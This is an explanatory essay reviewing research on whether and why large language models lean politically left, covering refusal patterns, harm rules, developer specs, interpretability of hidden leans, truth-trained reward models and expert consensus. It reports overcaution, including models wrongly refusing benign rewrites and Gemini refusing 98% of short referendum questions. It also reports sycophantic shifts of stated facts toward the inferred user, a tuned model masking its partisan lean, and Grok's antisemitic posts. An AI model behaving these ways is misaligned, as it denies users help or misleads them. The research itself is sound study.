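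*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher refusal rates for historically marginalised groups, such as transgender people, and lower rates for men. Among religions, models refused most often for Jews and Muslims. Christians were among the three groups with the lowest rates, but so were atheists, who in the United States are mostly on the left. This pattern fits a rule protecting vulnerable groups better than a preference for one party. Such a rule could still affect a political score, because criticism of those groups comes more often from one side. It could also explain why GPT-5.5 agreed to criticise Christianity but not Islam.

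Models are especially cautious about political subjects. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which a model has no good reason to refuse. In French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, models wrongly refused most often when the text concerned political ideologies. That category combines left and right, so the result does not show which side these refusals affect more.

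Refusals also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers attached short biographies of invented users to political requests. At the first attempt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of the requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9%, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. Llama's refusal rate varied more with the user's race (17 percentage points) than with the user's ideology (13 points).

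The language and length of a question can matter more than either. Barmettler found that Gemini refused 98% of Swiss referendum questions asked briefly in German, but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. With longer prompts, Grok refused 50% to 73% of the questions in French and about a quarter in German. The referendums were the same each time, so their political content can't explain the differences.

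A test that discards refusals can miss this effect entirely. In the invented example above, suppose the model refuses the forbidden statements instead of disagreeing with them. It would then agree with half of the remaining statements on each side, so its score would be zero. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) documents this problem in real data, though for nationality and in only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gap it found may reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than bias against a nationality.

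Refusals are now rare in ordinary writing tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 paired test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Grok 4 almost none, and Llama 4 Maverick 9%, the highest of six models. Even if all of Llama's refusals had been of right-wing requests, it would still have answered about 82% of those requests. Refusals alone therefore can't explain most of the lean, although softened answers might add to it.

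### What is missing from the before-and-after comparisons

Several teams have compared models before and after tuning, but they measured the effect of post-training as a whole, not of rules about harm alone. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado asked base models and chatbots for policy recommendations and had GPT-4o mini label their politics. The paper reports that the base models' recommendations were already mostly left-leaning, though usually less so than the chatbots'. Hagendorff argues that post-training introduces the lean, relying on Rozado's earlier finding that base models looked neutral, so the later result weakens his case.

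A developer could test whether the rules cause the lean by tuning two copies of one base model on the same material, except that one copy would get no examples about hate, harassment or misinformation. If the rules are the cause, that copy should score closer to the centre, including on taxes and healthcare. None of the studies covered here has done this, so the evidence for this explanation remains circumstantial.

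### Chatbots with different rules

If harm rules were the main cause, chatbots from companies with looser or more conservative rules shouldn't lean left. But in *The Washington Post*'s test, Grok and Gab's Arya both gave more left-only than right-only answers, while Gemini, whose developer has conventional rules about hate speech, was among the most balanced. These results count against a simple version of the explanation. However, a conservative company may still train its chatbot on text written by other chatbots, or start from a model that another company has already tuned, and either could carry over the effects of rules the company rejects.

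Grok doesn't lean left in everything it writes, either. Since October 2025 it has written Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI promotes as an alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments, using Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek as judges. All four judged Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right and was harsher on social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured.

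The difference can be a few words. In an example from *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), Wikipedia reports only that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against abortion, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A developer can evidently get right-leaning text from a model that gives left-leaning answers elsewhere, so the instructions for a particular product may matter more than the company's general rules about harm.

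### Rules written to counter a lean

Developers have also written rules about politics itself. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and, in one list, told models to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", to assume an objective point of view, and not to try to change anyone's mind.

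The 2025 revision kept both kinds of rule. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it forbids hateful content directed at protected groups, but also tells the model to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion and makes no topic off limits within its safety rules. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* gives an example of the looser approach, in which ChatGPT helps a user start a tobacco company without objecting on moral grounds. The rules can still conflict when a user asks for the best case for a view that many people consider hateful. Someone then has to decide which rule applies, and that decision could favour one side.

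Anthropic wants Claude to seem fair to people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, avoid volunteering political opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off the balanced default, for instance to help students practise debating. The absolute prohibitions cover things such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse material, on which the parties don't disagree. Less absolute judgements about harm leave more room for a lean, since Claude must weigh values including political freedom, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

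These rules also shape training. Anthropic rewards answers that come closer to a set of written traits, in what it calls character training, and one trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The company announced its work on even-handedness in November 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic repeated the aim of balanced answers in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

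When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes experts who saw the move as an appeal to the right more than an effort at neutrality. According to Gizmodo, Meta blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet, not its rules about harm. Meta hasn't disclosed Llama 4's training data, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

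One of Meta's remedies was to refuse less. EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions* reports Meta's figures, which show refusals falling from 7% to under 2% of questions on debated political and social issues. Independent results are mixed. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left lean of six models on the Political Compass, at −0.42, while GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18. But Maverick scored worst for even-handedness in Anthropic's test.

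xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so its changes are easier to follow. In July 2025 it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The timing doesn't prove that this one sentence was responsible. Still, the episode illustrates the risk of treating rules against hate as if they were only a source of political slant.

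When a company publishes its prompt, researchers can also experiment with it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's prompt and a second version, written with a conservative Christian worldview, to test a method for detecting ideological steering. The results suggest that such a method can work on the long prompts companies use.

### Hiding a lean and removing it

A rule has hidden a model's lean rather than removed it if the lean disappears from ordinary answers but returns when the rule is missing or the question leaves no room for balance. OpenAI says its goal is no political bias "in any direction", but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that the company's test measures only how ChatGPT expresses itself. A model with a hidden lean could pass that test.

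In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for the difference inside a model, using the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Neuman and colleagues also compared. In earlier work, she had trained a simple classifier on the tuned model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets well, and it defined a direction inside the model along which the two parties' language differed.

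Tam then gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base model's completions were partisan, though not always from the same side. It wrote that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The tuned model gave arguments for and against, or described the policy neutrally. Its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

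She next broke the internal activity into thousands of features and found five that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were active in the base model, but none was active in the tuned model on any of the 84 openings. When she strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but stopped it from affecting what the model wrote.

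"Cut" is probably too strong a word, because in Tam's earlier experiments, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction made it write partisan text and even reverse its stance. The single features moved the internal score far less than the whole direction did, so the link may only have been weakened. She also measured the base model with a direction learned from the tuned model, and warns that the base model's scores may not mean the same thing politically.

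A model can also know how the parties talk without leaning towards one of them. Changing the question gives better evidence of a hidden lean. When Neuman and colleagues made the tuned Llama that gave Tam balanced answers choose between options, it chose the liberal one on all ten items of the Pew index. Some of that score may come from the format, since the base version did the same, but a model that writes balanced essays won't necessarily be balanced when it has to choose.

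In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, six models moved to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The models that normally leaned furthest left moved the most, but this pattern is only suggestive because there were just six models and those that started on the left had more room to move right. Even so, a lean that changes with the audience looks more like a default than a settled set of opinions, with the model falling back on it when it has no information about the user.

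Whether hiding a lean is enough depends on what people use the model for. Someone who wants an explanation of the abortion debate needs only a balanced answer. A hidden preference matters more when the model makes choices on the user's behalf, such as deciding what to search for. A rule against endorsements would have stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from recommending Democrats in Convovo's study, but it might not have changed how often the model searched for them.

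## Do models lean left because the facts do?

The evidence supports some of the answers that political tests code as left. If a questionnaire asks whether human activity is warming the planet, a well-informed model will say yes, as nearly all climate scientists would, and the test will count that towards a left lean. Developers train models to be accurate, so a left lean on questions like this could simply come from getting the answer right.

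In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff argues that training models to be honest pushes them left, and that rules about harm do too. He points out that people on the far right are more likely to deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, so a model trained to be honest will contradict them more often.

This explanation can account for left-leaning answers to questions that evidence can settle. It can account for the whole lean only if models don't also lean left on questions of value. It also implies that an accurate model should give the right-wing answer where the evidence favours the right.

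### Where experts agree, and whose side it favours

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose five policy topics on which expert agreement has been stable for *From Delegates to Trustees*. Their sources include studies of climate research, surveys of economists about free trade, a survey of physicians about vaccination, and a US National Academies report on genetically modified (GM) crops. The table adds rent control, which they didn't cover. The last column is approximate because the politics of these issues vary by country and change over time.

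| Issue | What most experts accept | Which side it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Carbon emissions need to fall | Left |
| Vaccination | Childhood vaccination is important | Neither traditionally, though denial is now more common on the far right |
| Fluoride in tap water | It helps to prevent tooth decay | Neither traditionally |
| GM food | It is safe to eat | Neither in the United States; many European Greens oppose it |
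| Trade | Free trade is beneficial overall | Traditionally the right, now mixed |
| Rent control | It tends to reduce the supply of rented homes | Right |

Expert agreement therefore doesn't always favour the left. The clearest case where it does is climate change, but that is a standard topic in political tests, so a model that answers accurately could still get a left-leaning score on a typical questionnaire.

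Fulay and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether they supported a policy on each of the five topics, and then asked about the opposite policy. Of the 40 answers, 39 agreed with the experts. The exception came from Claude Sonnet, which rejected both allowing GM food and banning it. The models supported low tariffs as firmly as limits on carbon emissions, so they weren't simply choosing the left's traditional positions.

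This is only a weak test of whether models follow experts in both directions, because experts don't clearly disagree with today's left on any of the five topics. Free trade was once such a disagreement in the United States, but since Donald Trump raised tariffs, opposing tariffs no longer marks a person as right-wing. Rent control would have been a better topic.

The models also answered questions on ten other topics, which were chosen because experts disagree on them. They include abortion, immigration, the minimum wage and universal healthcare. By the usual American coding, 71 of the 80 answers were liberal, and expert agreement can't explain that lean. Most of the exceptions concerned prison sentences and affirmative action. For example, all four models rejected shorter sentences for violent crime.

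The same positions also appeared in the models' judgements about what was good for other people. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters, and the models predicted how each would vote and estimated how much each policy would benefit that voter in the short and long term. When the team gave most weight to the long-term benefits, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, which brought the votes closer to expert opinion. Support for more immigration also rose, from 59% to 92%, but this brought the votes closer only to the models' own default position. The models seem to have treated a disputed opinion much as they treated an established finding.

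### Dividing a score between facts and values

A single political score can combine accurate answers to factual questions with a preference on questions of value. Suppose a test has 60 items. Fifteen are factual, and the evidence supports the left-coded answer to each. The other 45 are about values. A model gives the left answer to 90% of the factual items and 60% of the value items. Each group contributes to the lean by

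share of the test × (share of left answers − 50%)

| Items | Number | Answered left | Contribution to the lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 15 | 90% | 10 points |
| Value | 45 | 60% | 7.5 points |
| All | 60 | 67.5% | 17.5 points |

All these figures are invented. The factual items make up a quarter of the test but produce more than half of the lean. On this test, the model leans left mostly because it is accurate, but it also has a left preference, because no fact can justify the remaining 7.5 points.

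The 10 points also depend on which facts the test's designers chose. If the evidence had favoured the right as often as the left, equally accurate answers would have added nothing to the lean, and the total would have been 57.5%. Researchers could distinguish the two parts by reporting factual and value items separately.

### Training models to prefer true statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most often cited for a link between truth and the left. It tested whether reward models, which score answers during preference training, would prefer left-wing statements after learning only to prefer true ones.

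The political test uses 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In one pair, the left statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right statement is that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model leans left if it gives the left statements higher scores on average.

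The team began with three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further, although the models also differed in data and training methods.

They then trained their own reward models to remove the influence of raters' opinions as far as possible. They started from base versions of Pythia with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used four sets of true and false statements:

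- TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.
- FEVER contains claims about people, places and other subjects, taken from Wikipedia.
- SciQ contains science questions.
- The fourth set contains 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote for the study.

The team trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times with different divisions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the reward model preferred the left-leaning statements on average. Larger models usually leaned further left, as Exler and colleagues later found for chatbots on the Wahl-O-Mat. The size comparison is cleaner here than among the existing reward models because all the models came from the Pythia family.

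The lean differed widely by topic. Each figure below is the study's general left–right effect plus its adjustment for that topic, averaged over the 12 combinations. A negative figure means the reward models scored left statements higher.

| Topic | Right statements' score minus left statements' |
| --- | --- |
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
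| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The reward models' lean doesn't seem to follow scientific agreement across topics. If it came from recognising well-supported claims, climate change should show one of the strongest leans. But the lean on labour unions was more than three times as large as on climate change, even though how much power unions should have is partly a question of values. The models also preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty, though established facts don't clearly favour them.

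### Why would truth training favour left-wing statements?

Hagendorff cites this experiment as support, and thinks models probably lean left because truthful models accept the scientific consensus. This explanation doesn't fit the design well, because Fulay and colleagues searched their datasets for political content and removed what they found before training. General science questions and facts from Wikipedia offer little direct evidence about unions or immigration. Many of the political statements are also proposals, which aren't true or false.

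The datasets could be slanted. To check, the team searched them for political keywords and read the matching examples. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other sets. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 checked 1,000 examples from each set, also found very little political content. The lean remained after the team removed the political examples, so explicit political content can't be the main cause. The datasets could still be slanted in subtler ways, such as in which subjects they cover.

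Another possibility is that true statements and left-wing statements share a style. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word and so favour the left. To test this, the team trained a much simpler program on the same data, using only single words and sequences of two or three, so it could learn style but very little meaning. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the program leaned much as the reward models did, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, there was no clear relationship between the program's lean and the reward models'. Broader features of style, such as a measured tone, could still matter, since a program that sees at most three words at a time would probably miss them.

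The left and right political statements may also differ in quality. A small Google model gave left statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave right statements only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5, which leans left on most tests, may have written weaker or less typical statements for the right. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statements that were inappropriate for their side, but this check could have missed a difference in persuasiveness.

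The remaining explanation is that the model already associated truth with the left before this training. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives this as one of two possible conclusions from the experiment. The other is that no dataset is completely objective. Pythia's original training data contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. If that data also tended to present left-wing claims as established and right-wing ones as disputed, training on any set of facts could strengthen the association.

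A simple control would be to train the same Pythia models to prefer the false statements. If the models associate truth with left-leaning views, these versions should lean right. If they still leaned left, the preference for truth could not be the cause. This control would test whether the association exists, but not whether it is justified.

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment, but a study of models' internal activity provides related evidence. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true or a false statement. The training examples came from Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. For example, a true statement that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film was paired with a false one that it is a romantic comedy. On new examples of this kind,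 the classifiers were right 94% to 99% of the time.

Kozlowski and colleagues then applied the classifiers to 360 statements on 12 controversial topics, including climate change, COVID-19 and election fraud. They expected liberals to endorse half of the statements and conservatives to endorse the other half. With no special instructions, the model (Llama 3.1 8B) represented most of the liberal claims as true. One classifier gave them a median probability of 86%. This could reflect accuracy, because some of the liberal claims are well established.

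But when the researchers told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median for the same liberal claims fell below 50% on all three kinds of classifier they tried. The evidence for the claims hadn't changed, so the model's internal representation of what is true depends partly on the perspective it has adopted. The facts still had some influence, since many of the conservative claims still registered as untrue and the model rarely denied climate change even in its conservative role.

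The results support the idea that a model's default perspective treats liberal claims as true. They don't show how often those claims are true, because the statements mix fact with opinion, and GPT-5 mini rather than experts predicted which side would endorse each one.

A model's answers can also vary with who is asking, even when nobody instructs it to take a side. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two models on politicised factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both gave more liberal answers to women than to men. Compared with their answers to white users, their answers were more liberal for Hispanic users and more conservative for Black users. If the answers depended only on the evidence, they would be the same for everyone.

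### Why mistakes tell more than correct answers

If the evidence supports the left-coded answer, an accurate model and a left-wing one will both give it, so correct answers can't show whether a model has a political preference as well as knowledge. But the evidence doesn't support mistaken answers, so if most of a model's mistakes favor one side, its knowledge of the facts can't be the reason.

The invented figures below show how this works. Each model answers 100 questions that have either a left-coded or a right-coded correct answer.

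| Model | Correct answer is left / right | Accuracy on left / right | Left answers in total | Mistakes towards left / right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 / 50 | 80% / 80% | 50 | 10 / 10 |
| B | 50 / 50 | 90% / 70% | 60 | 15 / 5 |
| C | 60 / 40 | 80% / 80% | 56 | 8 / 12 |

All three models are 80% accurate. Model C gives more left answers than right ones, but only because more of the correct answers are on the left. More of its mistakes are towards the right, because it has more left-coded answers to get wrong. Model B also gives more left answers, but accuracy can't explain its lean, because the correct answers are evenly divided between left and right and three quarters of its mistakes are towards the left.

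But one-sided mistakes don't prove that a model has a political motive. Suppose it has learned that left-coded answers are correct 60% of the time in some field. When it can't work out an answer, the left-coded one is its best guess, so its wrong guesses will be left-coded too. To interpret the direction of mistakes, researchers therefore need to know how often each side is right.

### Economic questions with published answers

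Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, applied this kind of test to 20 models. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, such as a rise in the minimum wage and its effect on employment. The model predicts whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. The correct answer is the one the study reported.

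To find the politically disputed cases, the team asked four language models what effect supporters of each of two economic outlooks would expect, without showing the models the result. The intervention-oriented outlook favours government action to correct market failures and reduce inequality, while the market-oriented outlook favours limited government. These correspond roughly to left and right on economic questions. The expected effects differed in 1,056 cases. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

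In 878 of the disputed cases, the published result matched one of the two predictions. It matched the intervention side's prediction in 507 (57.7%) and the market side's in 371 (42.3%). So the published evidence on these questions itself leans somewhat to the left.

On average, the 20 models were 70.3% accurate when the evidence supported the intervention side and 59.8% accurate when it supported the market side, so they followed the evidence more often than not in both directions. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the evidence supported intervention. The gap averaged 8.5 points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones.

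Differences in question difficulty explain only a small part of the gap. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate every question's difficulty, then compared 352 questions on each side, matched by difficulty and subject. The gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. It also persisted when they tested 16 of the models with five other wordings of the prompt.

Guessing is harder to rule out. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two possible answers to each question. A model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side with probability g. Its accuracy is then

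k + (1 − k) × g on questions where the intervention side is right

k + (1 − k) × (1 − g) on questions where the market side is right

The observed averages of 70.3% and 59.8% fit a model that knows the answer to 30% of the questions (k = 0.30) and guesses the intervention side on 57.5% of the rest (g = 0.575). That guessing rate is almost the same as the share of cases in which the intervention side was right, 57.7%. So a model with no political preference could produce the average gap if it had learned the overall balance of published results and guessed accordingly. Matching the questions by difficulty wouldn't remove this effect, because the model would still guess the same way.

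The direction of the mistakes helps to separate this kind of guessing from a stronger lean. Lee and colleagues measured it as

100 × (mistakes towards intervention − mistakes towards the market) / all mistakes

On the full set of 878 questions, a model that guessed in proportion to the published results would score about zero, because its mistakes in the two directions would balance. The commercial models averaged +2.3 and the open ones +7.3, which means that for every 100 mistakes, those towards intervention outnumbered those towards the market by about two in the commercial models and seven in the open ones. On average, the mistakes leaned slightly left, and 15 of the 20 models had positive scores.

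The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy, intervention side right | Accuracy, market side right | Direction of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +16.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −10.2 |

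GPT-5.2 had a ten-point gap in accuracy, but its mistakes were almost evenly balanced, as they would be if it guessed in line with the published results. Qwen 3 8B's mistakes leaned much further towards intervention than they would under that kind of guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model and had almost no gap. The newest models in the study generally had smaller gaps than the older ones, so better knowledge of economics doesn't seem to make models favour intervention more.

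The best evidence of a lean that accuracy can't explain comes from comparing models before and after tuning. The team tested the base and tuned versions of two Qwen models. Tuning made both more accurate on the disputed questions, but it also made their mistakes more one-sided. The score for direction rose from −2.0 to +9.6 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from +1.9 to +16.9 in the 8-billion-parameter model. If tuning had only improved the models' knowledge, their remaining mistakes should not have shifted to one side. But the finding comes from two models by one developer, and tuning could also have taught them to favour the more common answer when unsure.

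The gap also varied by subject. It was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade. Sensible guessing could explain this if published results favour intervention much more often in healthcare than in trade. Comparing each subject's gap with the balance of its published results would test this explanation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published results may themselves be unrepresentative, because researchers choose which questions to study and some findings are easier to publish than others.

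A model can also seem left-wing to its users when its mistakes are balanced or lean towards the market. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both erred more often towards the market in this test, but in Stray and colleagues' study, liberals approved of their answers to political requests more than conservatives did. Economic errors that favoured the left probably don't explain that difference.

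## If experts agree with the model, is the lean still a bias?

Suppose a chatbot says that people are warming the climate, that the government should tax carbon and that abortion should be legal. An American questionnaire would probably score all three answers as left-leaning. A defender could reply that most academics would answer the same way, so the chatbot is well informed rather than biased. That reply is convincing for the first answer, less so for the second and weak for the third, because expertise settles less of each successive question.

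### What experts can settle

Whether people are warming the climate is a question about cause and effect, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Scientists can check the answer against temperature records, the physics of carbon dioxide and the pattern of the warming, and nearly all of them agree that people are warming it.

A carbon tax raises factual questions too. Economists can estimate how far a given tax would cut emissions, how much it would add to fuel bills and which households would pay most. But the costs come now and many of the benefits come decades later, so anyone who wants to compare them has to decide how much a future benefit is worth today. The usual formula is

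present value = future benefit / (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years and r is the discount rate. Take $1,000 of damage that the tax would prevent in 100 years. At a rate of 1% it is worth $370 today, at 3% it is worth $52, and at 5% about $8. Economists can inform the choice of rate, for example by forecasting how much richer people will be in a century. Part of the choice, though, is a judgement about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count. Two economists could agree on every effect of the tax and still disagree about whether to have one.

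On abortion, doctors can report how safe the procedure is at each stage of pregnancy and when a fetus could survive outside the womb. Social scientists can study what happens after a country restricts access. These findings don't determine the moral status of a fetus, or how to weigh it against a woman's control over her own body. Moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people, but they disagree about the conclusion, and no experiment could show who is right.

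Users also have no straightforward way to fact-check a claim about values, as *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The nine models it tested took a side in almost all cases across 24 political issues, and all nine took the same side on eight of the issues. A user who consulted several chatbots might therefore mistake their agreement for confirmation.

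### The case for deferring, and the experts' own politics

Most people can't check a climate model or a vaccine trial themselves, so it makes sense for them to believe those who can, especially when many separate groups reach the same result and each could gain recognition by proving the others wrong. Following the evidence matters even more for a chatbot, because it answers millions of people and would mislead many of them if it stopped endorsing a finding whenever a political party disputed it.

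In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff argues that training for honesty and harmlessness pushes models left, and that attempts to remove the lean therefore work against those aims. His argument holds for the climate question, but for abortion it also needs the premise that legal abortion is the less harmful policy, which is what the two sides dispute.

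Critics of deferring to experts reply that experts are politically unrepresentative. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 studies of American academics for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes a wider range of viewpoints in universities. One large survey from 2016–17, weighted to represent full-time undergraduate teachers at four-year colleges, found that about 60% called themselves liberal or far left, 28% middle of the road and 12% conservative. By comparison, about a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal.

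The imbalance varies by field. The figures below come from a 2021 paper in which Langbert and Stevens compared the voter registrations of academics at top-ranked universities.

| Field | Registered Democrats per registered Republican |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropology | 42.2 |
| Sociology | 27.0 |
| English | 26.8 |
| Biology | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 |
| Economics | 3.0 |

Ratios like these make the profession look more one-sided than it is, because they leave out people in neither party. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched staff at 33 leading state universities to voter records. At the average university, 41% were Democrats and 12% were Republicans, and most of the rest were unregistered or had no party. At the 14 universities where they could identify departments, Democrats ranged from 35% in engineering to 63% in history,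 and Republicans made up at most 15% of any field. Surveys may also miss some conservatives. In follow-up interviews for one respected survey, people who hadn't replied were slightly more conservative than those who had. Even so, Shaw and Siddiqi found only one study in which conservatives outnumbered liberals, a Florida survey that the state's faculty union had told its members to ignore.

The objection is weaker for the carbon tax than the overall figures suggest. Economists have the most relevant expertise, and economics is the least lopsided field in the table. Anthropology and sociology, the most lopsided, have little to contribute on how much a tax would reduce emissions.

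Journalists are not experts on any of the three questions, but they choose which experts to quote, and models learn partly from news articles. In early 2022, researchers at Syracuse University's Newhouse School surveyed 1,600 American journalists. About 36% identified as Democrats, 3.4% as Republicans and 52% as independents. The survey summary doesn't say which way the independents lean, so the profession's overall balance is less clear than the gap between the two parties.

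### Do researchers' politics change their findings?

A claim is true or false whatever the politics of the person who tested it. The fact that scientists vote Democratic, for example, isn't evidence against human-caused warming. Critics have a better argument when they say that politics might affect which methods researchers choose and which results reviewers accept. In a field with few conservatives, fewer people would be looking for errors that favour the left.

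Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for this effect in an experiment where 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The 158 researchers had first stated whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

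Borjas and Breznau found that, after adjusting for researchers' disciplines and experience, teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. The gap was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates. Five choices in setting up the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the gap. But the unadjusted averages were much closer together, and most estimates in every group were near zero.

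The result may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reanalysed the data and traced the finding to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted it. Once they corrected the error, the link with ideology was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ideology had an effect, though the reanalysis doesn't rule one out.

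Borjas and Breznau also describe two experiments on reviewing, which don't depend on the disputed data. In one, psychologists judged manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion. Those who leaned left rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that student activists had greater well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. These experiments give the critics some support, but they tested how researchers judge a study, not what they find when they run one.

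Expert agreement should therefore get more deference on some findings than on others. Estimates of how immigration affects support for welfare depend heavily on how researchers set up the statistical model, so their preferences could influence the result. The finding that humans are causing global warming rests on several independent kinds of measurement, and a shared political preference would have to distort all of them in the same direction to account for it.

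A chatbot can't avoid the problem by taking the midpoint between the parties' positions. Suppose one party claims people have caused all the recent warming, and the other claims they have caused half. The midpoint is 75%. If the second party then changes its claim to none, the midpoint falls to 50%, although no measurement has changed. A chatbot that followed this rule would be wrong about a settled fact, and a party could change the chatbot's answers by taking a more extreme position.

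Wikipedia's neutrality rule, which Vlahos and colleagues adapted for their comparison with Grokipedia, is more careful. In their version, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints in proportion, doesn't exaggerate fringe views and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. Somebody still has to judge which views are significant and which claims are seriously contested. If editors rely on academics and journalists for that, the argument about the experts' politics applies here too.

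Whether agreement with experts looks left-wing also depends on the issues tested, since experts tend to side with the left on climate change but with the right on rent control. The choice of questions can matter even when experts aren't the baseline. When Barmettler tested nine models on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and Greens. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than a political lean.

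### What each standard would demand

Expert opinion is one of several standards a developer could adopt. The table shows what each would require if the chatbot applied it strictly to all three questions.

| Standard | Are people warming the climate? | Should the government tax carbon? | Should abortion be legal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
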